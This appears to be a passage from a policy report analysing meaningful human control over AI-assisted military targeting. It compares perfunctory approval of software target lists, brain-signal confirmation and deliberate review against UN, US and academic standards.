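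An exhausted operator might be unable to judge the four-hundredth target nomination of the day. Responsibility could then trace back to the commander who set the pace, provided that the commander understood how it would affect the checks. But the tracing condition fails if the commander does not know how often the software is wrong and the engineers who do know are unaware of how officers use it, even if the log has a name beside every approval.

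On this account, control does not require a person at the controls, because a well-designed system could respond to the right reasons with nobody watching. A person's presence is also not enough, because an operator who understands nothing adds no control.

Deciding whose reasons count is harder. A system that always carries out a commander's wish for a quick strike responds to that commander's reasons but not to the reasons for protecting people who live next to the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to relevant *moral* reasons, so obeying orders would not be enough. They do not list all of those reasons, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions provide a minimum list for war.

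### What a commander can do before launch

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the lawyer Jonathan Kwik turned the standard into something closer to a planning procedure. Three elements of his framework concern preparation. **Awareness** means knowing how the weapon works and fails, and what is in the area where it will operate. **Weaponeering** means choosing a weapon and its settings to suit the target. **Context control** means limiting the conditions in which the weapon operates, for instance by restricting where and how long it is used.

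A commander might use a drone that circles an area and attacks air-defence radars by itself. The commander gains awareness by learning from test reports that the drone sometimes attacks weather radars, and from a map that there is one at a nearby airport. Weaponeering here consists of narrowing the range of radar signals the drone will attack and choosing a smaller warhead. The commander exercises context control by confining the drone to a strip of desert for 20 minutes. All of this happens before launch, so the commander can shape the attack even without being able to call the drone back. Weaponeering and context control depend on awareness, because a commander who did not know about the weather-radar problem would not know which signals to exclude or which area to avoid.

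### Holding the switch and judging the attack

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that wording when it revised the directive in January 2023.

In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the US government explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends. A person can also judge an attack carefully and leave its execution to a machine, which may hit the chosen target more accurately than a human would. The "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

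The distinction is sound, and it identifies what is wrong with perfunctory approval, in which the operator controls whether the attack proceeds but does not assess whether it is lawful. But judgment without control is also inadequate. An officer may study a target for an hour, reasonably conclude that the attack is lawful and fire a missile that nobody can divert. If a school bus pulls up beside the target ten seconds later, the officer's judgment may change, but the missile will still hit. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, so a military that thinks five seconds is appropriate can comply as easily as one that insists on an hour.

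In the last week of talks held by a UN expert group in 2026, governments argued over the chair's proposal to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the older phrase might suggest that a person must keep control of the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control, and that the essential thing is human judgment about the effects an attacker expects. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original order but could accept the new one.

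Singapore resisted a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. This is a strong objection to requiring a human veto in every case, but a weaker one for planned strikes on buildings, where an attacker rarely has only seconds to act unless the military has set that pace itself.

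The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between the two sides, telling the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It also shared New Zealand's concern that a person might decide what the law requires and then do nothing to carry it out. Bangladesh came closest to addressing perfunctory approval when it warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

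### The UN text

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular types of weapon through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, the group tried to agree on the elements of a future instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should ensure this by having a human assess the legal obligations and by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The weapon system should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning as it operates, without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have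 a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism.

The same draft asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but did not define the bias or specify how to test for it. It also recommended understandable interfaces and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Those measures address over-reliance, but not orders to adopt a target list without checking it.

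The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later summarised it for the treaty's members. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and contains measures for putting them into practice. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, adds that the final elements still include measures against automation bias and state that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to machines.

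The text also became weaker in other respects, most clearly on predictability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that before the March session, some participants complained that the draft left out previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The language was back by July, when the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a paragraph requiring the operation of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final version dropped this requirement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

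The ICRC had wanted two further limits. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. The second would restrict the weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone uses them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

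This second limit would reduce status errors, because a tank remains a military object wherever it is. But it would not have protected the school in Minab unless the weapon that struck it counted as autonomous.

### Whether approval systems fall under the text

The December draft applied to weapons combined with other technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". It did not mention decision-support systems or brain–computer interfaces. A weapon still met the definition if a person only set its parameters, for instance by telling a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley.

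The final version leaves out cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing, 日本時事新聞 reports. This exclusion matters more for target lists. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that a related phrase, "specific group of targets", means a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people choose only a category and the system picks the objects within it, the system remains covered.

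The text would therefore not normally cover a commander who uses Maven to choose one building and the time of the strike. On paper, it would not cover an officer who accepts a nomination and orders an attack either. If the officer accepts the nomination without looking at it, one could argue that the software determined the target and the officer only passed it on. The chair's explanation gives that argument some support, but it was about groups and categories of targets and did not address how much thought a decision needs before it counts as the person's own.

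Automation bias mainly affects people who approve or reject a machine's recommendations, yet their approval may take the system outside the scope of the only UN text with a clause on automation bias. The rest of the law of armed conflict still applies, including the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction but covers both kinds of system. It classes a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected as "semi-autonomous" and still requires appropriate human judgment, but it does not require the special review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need.

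Brain–computer interfaces raise the question of what counts as human intervention. If a brain response only flags an image and a person later chooses the target and the timing, the system is outside the UN definition. The same is true if a soldier deliberately fires by imagining the push of a button. Neural confirmation is less clear. A government could argue that a human always intervenes, because the weapon never fires without a response from the operator's brain. An opponent could argue that a P300 is not evidence of a decision, so the operator has not determined the target, and that the classifier's output sets the timing.

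No agreed wording settles the matter, but the second argument is more convincing because it would be odd if such a response could exempt a weapon from rules about human judgment.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its intended purpose. The text could therefore cover a weapon with a fully automatic mode even if its owner planned to have a human approve each target. It is unclear how this fits with the exclusion for targets that people choose themselves, and governments are likely to disagree about it.

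### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The final report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Many governments wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding protocol. In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 states had voted for a resolution urging the treaty's members to begin them. Five, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had voted against. The treaty's members, however, decide by consensus rather than by vote.

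The United States proposed a non-binding document with a first version due by the end of 2029. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the conference agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

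The conference endorsed the September elements as the basis for this work. According to 日本時事新聞, the group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It will then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces both the Swiss foreign ministry's statement welcoming "a significant step forward" and a news report describing a minimal consensus that campaigners found disappointing. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The group must now write an instrument instead of a list of elements, but any government can still block the result.

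The elements do not yet create new obligations. The United Nations transcript shows that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant human control. Russia has said that each state should decide what form human control takes. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, whom Løvold quotes, complained that militaries already use autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". A treaty based on the September definition might leave much of that use unregulated.

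### Six tests

The proposals overlap enough to yield six tests for any form of approval, although no government has adopted all six.

| Test | Question | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of target and context | Does the person know what the target is, why the software proposed it and who is nearby? | Article 36; Horowitz and Scharre; Roff and Moyes; Kwik |
| Time | Can the person use that knowledge before the attack? | Roff and Moyes |
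| Usable veto | Can the person stop the attack after target selection and before force is applied? | Roff and Moyes; in part, the deactivation measure in the GGE on LAWS draft |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Would the outcome change if the target were unlawful? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; in part, the US idea of judgment |
| Predictability | Can the person foresee what the system will do and with what effects? | Roff and Moyes; Kwik; ICRC |
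| Traceable responsible person | Does someone who understands the system answer for what it does? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; in part, Article 36 and the UN text |

The veto is the most disputed requirement. Roff and Moyes want humans to be able to intervene in time, whereas Israel, Singapore and Turkey object to anything that implies continuous control. In Kwik's account, a commander can exercise most of the control before launch. Some of this disagreement disappears once the type of attack is clear, since a reviewer with a list of buildings usually has time to wait, unlike a crew facing an incoming missile.

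Governments also disagree about predictability, as the September text shows. According to the chair, the text still requires that people be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects, which is weaker than requiring the system to behave predictably. For target lists, this understanding must also cover the software's errors, so that an officer who knows the program mistakes pipes for launchers can check for pipes.

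The proposals also disagree about responsibility. Under the UN text, states and individuals are responsible whatever the machine does, so a commander can be liable without understanding the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that control was already missing in that case. This report uses their tracing condition, the stricter of the two, because holding someone responsible after an attack does not show that anyone was in control during it.

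None of the proposals sets a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be too long for a missile defence crew and far too short for a reviewer checking whether a building is still a barracks. It is better to judge review time by the check that the target requires.

The definitions also differ on whether the person must decide consciously. Horowitz and Scharre ask for conscious decisions, and Roff and Moyes reject a button press without awareness. The tracking condition does not require this, so a system that responded reliably to the right reasons could meet it even if no person consciously considered the individual target.

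## Applying the standards to a brain response and to a click

Few lawyers have asked whether a brain response may lawfully trigger a weapon. Koecke, who gives the most detailed answer, says it may not, because the operator has no chance to stop the shot. An operator who clicks through a target list could stop any of the attacks but hardly ever does. It isn't obvious which operator has more control.

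### Koecke's case against firing on a brain response

Koecke's example is the unmanned vehicle whose machine gun is triggered by a soldier's brain response. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or buys a new weapon or means of warfare must determine whether using it would break the law. States don't normally review soldiers this way, but Koecke argues that this soldier is part of the weapon system because the gun cannot fire without that particular brain. Someone who captured the vehicle could not fire its gun as they could a captured rifle. The review must therefore cover the soldier's brain response as well as the gun.

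The argument then has five steps:

1. A soldier who means to hit only lawful targets has control of a weapon if that intention leads, with reasonable certainty, to hitting only lawful targets. If the soldier does not consciously give the command to fire, control requires supervising the attack with the power to veto it.
2. The gun fires on the earliest detectable sign of the soldier's reaction, which leaves no moment for a veto.
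3. Good test results cannot make up for the missing veto, because the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations and not only before them.
4. The same soldier could decide consciously instead. This precaution is feasible, and Koecke thinks the soldier would do at least as well.
5. A weapon designed to do without that precaution, and without a military need that outweighs it, violates distinction and proportionality in its normal use. It is therefore unlawful from the start.

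Koecke also applies Kwik's three elements of control. The soldier can gain awareness by learning in simulations which situations and states of mind lead to errors. Weaponeering is also possible, since the soldier can decide whether the interface suits a mission and can switch it off at any time. The weapon fails on context control, because Koecke takes this to include a "persistent connection" through which the operator can abort an attack. That reading is demanding, since a commander who sends a radar-hunting drone that cannot be recalled over a strip of desert would not meet it either.

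### Whether the steps hold

The claim that there is no moment for a veto is true of a machine gun but not of every weapon. If the brain response launched a drone that needed ten minutes to reach its target, the operator could have ten minutes to call it back.

Engineers could also add a delay before the gun fires. In the example of 1,000 nominations, neural confirmation approved 860. Pausing the image stream for two seconds after each approval would add about 29 minutes to the original 100 seconds. Ten-second pauses would add nearly two and a half hours. Both would still be faster than spending 20 seconds on every nomination.

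Two seconds might be enough to see that an apparent rocket launcher is a load of pipes, but not to find out who is in the building behind it. The operator's silence would count as consent, so a tired operator could approve targets by doing nothing. Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, expects human reviewers to be reluctant to overrule such systems because they would believe that neuroscience supports the result and know that taking time to think would reduce the speed for which the military bought the system. Noll concludes that a review thorough enough to satisfy the law would eliminate the speed advantage.

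The law probably doesn't require a veto after the command to fire, either. Nobody can call back a rifle bullet, and Koecke accepts a gun that fires when a soldier imagines pushing a button. That soldier can't stop the bullets, but could have hesitated before giving the command. A more defensible requirement is that a person has the chance, before or after the command, to consciously consider the particular target and reject it. Neural confirmation provides no such chance. The operator can end the session, but that means giving up every later target, and it comes too late for the target that has just triggered the gun.

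The third step, on testing, is more doubtful. Koecke discusses a test in which a soldier would watch a simulation while the interface recorded which images triggered it, and would then judge the same images consciously. If the two sets of answers nearly always matched, the soldier could predict that the weapon would act as they would consciously choose. Koecke replies that a military cannot test once and then stop taking care. But it could keep testing, for instance by checking each operator before every shift and suspending those who did badly. Koecke also concedes that other lawyers might apply the duty of care only to specific attacks. On that view, states could lawfully develop and buy the system, and would owe constant care when they used it.

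The results so far would not support such a prediction anyway. Koecke cites a 2017 US Army study in which participants had to pick out people carrying guns and spare people without them. The median error rate was between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, the conscious alternative. That step also explains why Koecke treats this weapon more strictly than an autonomous one. An autonomous weapon might distinguish targets better than a person, but Koecke thinks a soldier's brain response cannot do better than the same soldier's conscious decision.

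A brain response recorded before a misleading suggestion appears could beat a conscious decision made after it. But the soldier could also decide consciously before seeing the suggestion. In the simulated drone flight by Baker and colleagues, participants' stated confidence was a better guide than their EEG. So the best conscious procedure probably beats the brain response, as long as the military uses it.

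Neural confirmation could be an improvement if the real alternative is an operator who clicks through a list, since in the worked example it removed nearly half of the wrong targets and clicking removed none. This comparison would still be a poor legal defence for a military, because the Protocol requires precautions that are practically possible, and the carelessness of an army's own reviewers does not show that careful review is impossible.

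Koecke similarly argues that a military can't cite the pace of combat as its reason for needing faster weapons if its own choice of such weapons sped combat up. The same reasoning applies to a commander who sets a daily quota of targets and then says there is no time to check them.

Koecke also argues that a ban would put neither side at a disadvantage, since it would bind both. This assumes that the enemy obeys the ban and does not turn to fully autonomous weapons, but the argument does not settle either point. The case that militaries need brain signals to keep up has also weakened. In 2014, Noll wrote that people detect and classify targets in 200 milliseconds, much faster than a computer. Software now marks probable targets in drone video, and an image program usually beat the EEG in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so a military that cared only about speed would not use brain signals.

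Koecke's conclusion therefore holds for a weapon that fires at once, mainly because a conscious decision is available and there is little military reason to do without it. But it is one lawyer's reading, and a state that reads the law differently may never have to defend its view in public. States carry out these reviews themselves and usually keep them secret. According to Noll, nine of the Protocol's 158 parties had a formal review procedure. The United States and Israel are not parties, although Koecke says that the duty to review weapons arguably binds every state. In *Neurotechnology & the law*, Lloyd and Lambert (September 2026) still saw "profound gaps" in the law on military neurotechnology.

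### Whether proportionality needs words

Noll's more basic objection is that a brain response cannot apply the rule of proportionality at all. Applying the rule means imagining civilian harm that hasn't happened and judging whether it would be excessive, which requires weighing lives against a military gain although the two have no common unit. Noll finds it hard to see how anyone could do either unconsciously in the time available.

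Some defences only have to detect a threat. For example, when a jet's sensor detects ultraviolet light from an approaching missile, the aircraft releases decoys. But to decide whether a person is a lawful target, someone has to compare what they see with legal criteria. Noll calls this comparison "re-cognition" to distinguish it from merely perceiving the person.

Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't reason in words either. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith" and allows a fairly broad margin of judgment. An experienced soldier may see a crowded street and hold fire before putting any reason into words. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges broader arguments that machines must not make these decisions because they lack human understanding or compassion.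 A standard that only an ideal human could meet would also disqualify many soldiers.

This is a good reply to the claim that lawful decisions require an inner conversation, but it is less effective against Noll's more modest condition that someone should ideally be able to reconstruct and justify the decision in words afterwards. A soldier who fired within half a second can explain that the man was aiming a rifle at the platoon, and a witness can contradict him. An operator whose brain signals confirmed the target could say only that the system had detected a response to one of several images shown that second.

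The reply also suits soldiers under fire better than officers working through a list of buildings. For planned attacks, armed forces have commanders discuss the law with legal advisers, and Noll thinks this is because nobody can turn distinction and proportionality into a computer script. Officers who give perfunctory approval skip that discussion too. An officer who checked only that a listed person was male could give no reason why the man was a lawful target, except that the software had listed him.

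Noll tests the idea by imagining a machine built from recordings of legal experts' brain activity, eye movements and spoken judgments as they assess simulated attacks. Researchers turn the patterns into software, the experts correct its mistakes, and the finished program handles standard cases and passes unusual ones to a commander with a legal adviser. Noll is not satisfied with this machine because it separates legal skill from putting reasons into words and arguing about them with colleagues, although it should satisfy anyone who believes that thinking is nothing more than brain activity.

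That objection is harder to sustain in its original form now that language models can write a proportionality assessment and answer questions about it. But Noll also suggests that the law was written for people who perceive and judge with the same body. Taken strictly, this condition would rule out ordinary military staffs, in which an analyst looks at the footage, a lawyer knows the rule and a commander decides. These staffs manage because their members can question each other, so the ability to give and challenge reasons seems a better requirement than a single body, and neither a brain response nor a click includes any reasons.

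### A veto that nobody uses

Of the six tests drawn from the arms-control debate, perfunctory approval clearly passes only the one for a usable veto. By definition, it fails the test for responsiveness to reasons. It usually fails the knowledge test because the operator has read little more than the label, even if the footage is one click away. Results on the time test vary, since some operators have quotas that leave no time to check and others have time they don't use. There may be a responsible person, but a name in a log doesn't show that anyone understood the system.

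An operator who approves 97 per cent of proposed targets is very predictable. A commander who knows how often the software is wrong can forecast fairly well how many wrong targets will get through, but nobody can foresee which ones.

Some writers care most about whether the operator can refuse a target, even if the operator never does. *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina, 2019) calls for users of brain–machine interfaces to have an "unconditional possibility to override" them. Koecke similarly puts the ability to hesitate and reconsider at the centre of human control. On this view, an operator who approved every target today may still refuse one tomorrow because a colleague has mentioned a mistake or a picture looks wrong. A new commander could order proper checks without replacing any equipment. The Protocol also requires attackers to cancel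 or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Someone who has no way to stop the attack cannot obey that rule, even after learning of the mistake.

Others hold that judgment counts only if someone exercises it. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that debates about weapons have paid too much attention to control and too little to whether anyone judges the attack. The title refers to the AI company Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, which seemed to imply that the main safeguard is a human who authorises each attack. Villar replies that this human may contribute only "nominal input". Decision-support software turns data into finished target profiles, which don't tell the operator enough about the situation to judge whether the target is lawful. By this standard, neural confirmation and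 perfunctory approval both fail, and the operator's unused veto only makes perfunctory approval look better than it is.

Villar overstates the effect of the software. A finished profile makes it easier to skip the footage, but an analyst who opens the footage can still judge it. Villar accepts software that only displays information, but that software can also have careless users. Villar's central point still stands, because a veto doesn't protect the people at a wrongly chosen address if the operator never considers using it.

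The disagreement partly comes from two meanings of "could have refused". An operator has the formal power to refuse if there is a button for it, but has a realistic capacity to refuse only if some evidence that might plausibly appear on the screen would also lead them to press it. An operator who would approve a building marked as a hospital has the button but not the capacity, while one who is careless about trucks but would refuse to approve the hospital has the button and some capacity.

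The capacity can also fade. According to one of the officers who described Lavender, operators did checks at first. If so, they stopped checking even though their formal power hadn't changed. This supports both sides, because it shows that people can stop using their judgment, which is why a formal veto isn't enough, but also that the same people with the same equipment had been able to do better.

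A veto is therefore necessary for control over individual planned attacks but far from sufficient. Perfunctory approval has the advantage that a military could fix it with more staff, fewer targets or different orders, whereas adding a conscious decision to neural confirmation would make it a different procedure. Until those changes are made, however, an operator who never refuses a target protects nobody, while neural confirmation may at least reject the truck with the irrigation pipes.

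### Limits set before the attack

A third group of writers doubts that control requires a person to approve each target. Wood (2026) argues that people can control even a weapon they cannot call back, as long as they understand it and limit beforehand what it can do. Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, control depends on having a human in the policy loop.

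In Wood's example, an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from heavy farm or construction machinery. As with the radar-hunting drone, a commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from places where such machinery is in use, or use it on farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still in the fields. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the commander still controlled the weapon but not the outcome. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building occupied by enemy fighters accepts a similar risk.

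Schraagen (2024) argues that human control is possible because military systems have bounded autonomy. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" so that people can take responsibility for autonomous weapons. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example in which direct human control makes things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, under the flight manual, the pilot must stay "out of the loop" because the computer sets the angle more reliably. Kahn would rely on testing, training and clear rules instead of simply placing a human in front of the machine.

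The comparison is limited because a good launch looks much the same every time and engineers can measure whether it succeeded. The lawfulness of a strike, however, depends on facts that the weapon's sensors may not record, such as whether a barracks has become a school. Even the F/A-18 pilot has instructions to monitor the launch closely.

Limits set in advance could make neural confirmation much safer. A commander could confine the armed vehicle to a fenced strip with no civilians in it, for one hour, and cap the number of shots. But most of the control would come from these limits, and the commander would have nearly as much control if an image classifier replaced the operator. The weapon might therefore be acceptable under the third view without the brain response counting as human approval. Limits also work best on a machine with stable weaknesses. The anti-tank weapon consistently confuses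 the same kinds of vehicle, whereas an operator's brain response varies with tiredness, instructions and how often targets appear.

A commander can also limit a target list, for example by excluding homes or any building that nobody has photographed in the past month. The second rule might have stopped the strike in Minab if someone had looked at the new photograph. Yet Wood is more critical of target lists than of autonomous weapons, because a weapon that carries out a plan extends the user's will, while users of decision-support software are tempted to "offload" their will by deferring to its recommendations. They may then have no meaningful control, even if they formally make every decision to strike.

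Wood explains how a weapon out of human reach could be under control while a list that humans approve is not. Someone about to release a weapon has to think about everything that could go wrong, because there will be no later chance to do so. Someone who receives a recommendation comes in after the software has framed the choice. This psychological difference is real, but Wood goes too far in calling it a difference in kind. A commander can choose a list's categories and score threshold as carefully as a weapon's hunting area, or be careless about both. Wood also accepts that design and training can keep some decision-support software from having this psychological effect.

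Uncomfortably, Wood's account also implies that the commanders who used Lavender had control if they knew that about one name in ten was wrong and chose their threshold accordingly, because they would have understood the tool and set the rule. Wood could still call their conduct unlawful, since in Wood's view someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses that control criminally.

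The tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is stricter, since it requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Wood objects with the example of a thermostat whose owner forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat doesn't respond to that reason, yet it is plainly under the owner's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that their "system" includes the people who use a device, so the failure lies in the owner and the thermostat together.

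This dispute is partly about whether to call the same conduct a loss of control or negligent control. But the stricter usage is more helpful for a standard meant to protect civilians, because a military could satisfy Wood's definition while knowingly accepting far too many wrong targets, and some other rule would have to stop it. Wood assumes throughout that users are competent and act in good faith.

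### Three hard cases

Suppose an inspector secretly replaces all the pictures on a list of 1,000 nominations with pictures of harmless things, such as tractors, sheds and trucks carrying pipes. At the rates in the worked example, the operator who clicks through the list approves 970. Neural confirmation approves about 100, or 390 if it does as badly as the classifier in the experiment with unarmed people. A careful reviewer would probably stop after a few dozen pictures and report a problem with the list.

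This case favours neural confirmation over perfunctory approval, because the pictures affect the result. But an image classifier would pass the same test with no human involved. The inspector could also leave the pictures of launchers in place and change the coordinates to those of a school. The list would then pass both neural confirmation and the operator's click. Only someone who compared the coordinates with another source would notice the change.

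In the second case, the operator's brain responds to a target that the operator would have refused. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a group of soldiers, shooting a wolf that took one of his goats. The operator's brain responds to the rifle, and the machine gun fires a second before the operator sees the wolf.

The operator decided only to start a session and never made a decision about the man with the rifle. A defender of the weapon could reply that the operator, like the soldier with the grenade, knew such things might happen and went ahead anyway. But that soldier had decided that this particular building was worth the risk. Recording that the operator confirmed the target attributes to them a choice they would have rejected.

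This case counts heavily against neural confirmation and only slightly in favour of perfunctory approval. An operator with a button could have waited and spared the man, but one who clicks on every nomination labelled "armed man" would not have. The log would be just as misleading about how much thought went into the decision.

The third operator has orders never to refuse. If the operator works with a list, they can still disobey by pressing the button to refuse, and soldiers must disobey orders that are manifestly unlawful. But if refusing means punishment, few will do it for a target that merely looks doubtful. Their approval is then no longer deliberate, however long they study each picture, because they could not realistically have refused. Writers who value the capacity to refuse therefore have to consider both whether operators have a button and what happens to those who press it.

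With neural confirmation, no one needs to give that order, since the equipment already prevents the operator from refusing a particular target. An operator who objects can take off the cap or look away, but this means refusing the whole task, which is more visible than rejecting one name on a list and probably harder.

Humans can still have control over targeting when an operator is ordered never to refuse a target. A gunner who fires at coordinates from headquarters may have no say in the choice of target, and this can be acceptable if somebody at headquarters examined that choice. It becomes dangerous if headquarters and the operator each assume that the other is checking the target.

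### The four set-ups against the six tests

The table applies each test to a planned attack on a target that software has nominated. It assumes typical conditions for each set-up, so particular systems could do better or worse.

| Test | Perfunctory approval | Neural confirmation | Neural flag with review | Deliberate approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of target and context | Fails: the operator has read little beyond the label | Fails: the operator glimpses a picture, which does not show why the software chose the target or who else may be nearby | Depends on the review, since the flag adds no facts about the target | Passes if the reviewer has sources other than the record the software used |
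| Time | Varies: a quota may leave no time, or the operator may not use it | Fails: the system acts before the operator can think the target over | Passes if reviewers have enough time for every flagged image | Passes: the reviewer has time for the checks the target needs |
| Usable veto | Passes, unless orders or punishment make refusal unrealistic | Fails: the operator can end the session but not stop a particular attack | Passes: a person decides after seeing the flag | Passes for as long as someone can still hold back or recall the weapon |
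| Responsiveness to reasons | Fails: the operator would approve almost anything | Partly passes: the outcome changes if the object looks wrong, but not if only its legal status is wrong | Depends on the review | Passes for any reason that the evidence reveals |
| Predictability | Partly passes: almost everything gets through, so the results depend on the software's errors | Partly passes: tests give average error rates, but the brain response varies with the person and the images | Partly passes: the flags vary in the same way, but the reviewer can reject bad ones | Passes if the reviewer knows the software's usual errors |
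| Traceable responsible person | Partly passes: the log has a name, but the condition holds only if a commander understands how little the operator checks | Partly passes: a commander may understand the risks, but the operator did not choose the particular target | Passes if the reviewer understands the software and the flag | Passes if the reviewer or commander understands the software |

The tests don't carry equal weight, so counting the entries would not give a useful score. A commander who cares most about catching obvious mistakes would look at responsiveness and might prefer neural confirmation to a careless click. Someone who wants a person to be able to stop a particular attack would look at the veto and prefer the click.

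Better technology could change some of the entries. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, imagine an interface in which AI analyses what a soldier sees and sends its findings directly to the soldier's brain. This could improve the entry for knowledge. But the brain response might then be a reaction to the AI's finding rather than to the scene, in which case the soldier would be confirming the finding with a signal that the AI had helped to produce.

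## Designs meant to make approval more than a formality

Designs to fix perfunctory approval try to make officers look at targets and think before approving them. Neural confirmation needs a different design because the operator already looks at the target but cannot refuse it. Most of the evidence for either kind of design comes from roads, airports, hospitals and offices.

### A minimum review time

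In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The rule would not cover defences such as Trophy, which destroys incoming rockets within milliseconds.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* derives the five-second figure mainly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Five seconds is midway between two thresholds that ARI gives: people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and extra time helps less after about seven.

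The driver study that ARI cites doesn't support such a neat figure. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a motorway with four or six other cars. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds.

| What participants had to reproduce | Clip length beyond which they did not measurably improve |
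|---|---|
| Sideways position (roughly, the lane) | 3 seconds |
| Number of cars | 7 seconds |
| Overall positions | 12 seconds |
| Relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

None of the clips lasted five seconds. Lu and colleagues conclude that no single lead time suits every situation, because the time people need depends on the traffic. They also say that the experiment mostly tested perception rather than understanding, and may underestimate the time real drivers need.

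ARI's argument against a much longer delay is even weaker. ARI cites research in which soldiers identified targets less well when position data arrived about ten seconds late. Old data caused that decline, which doesn't imply that a reviewer will do worse after thinking about a parked truck for ten seconds.

More time does help with perceptual errors. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which radiologists detected 30 per cent of subtle cancers when they saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second, and 74 per cent when they had no time limit. Five seconds might well be enough to spot the irrigation pipes.

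A brief look is not enough to find out whether a barracks has become a school, unless a recent photograph is already on the screen. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, similarly notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that confirming that a picture shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

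A five-second minimum between recommendation and attack would take little time, up to 83 minutes for a list of 1,000 nominations, but it would change little for such lists. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target already took four times as long. An officer who approved a target almost instantly would also comply if the strike came an hour later.

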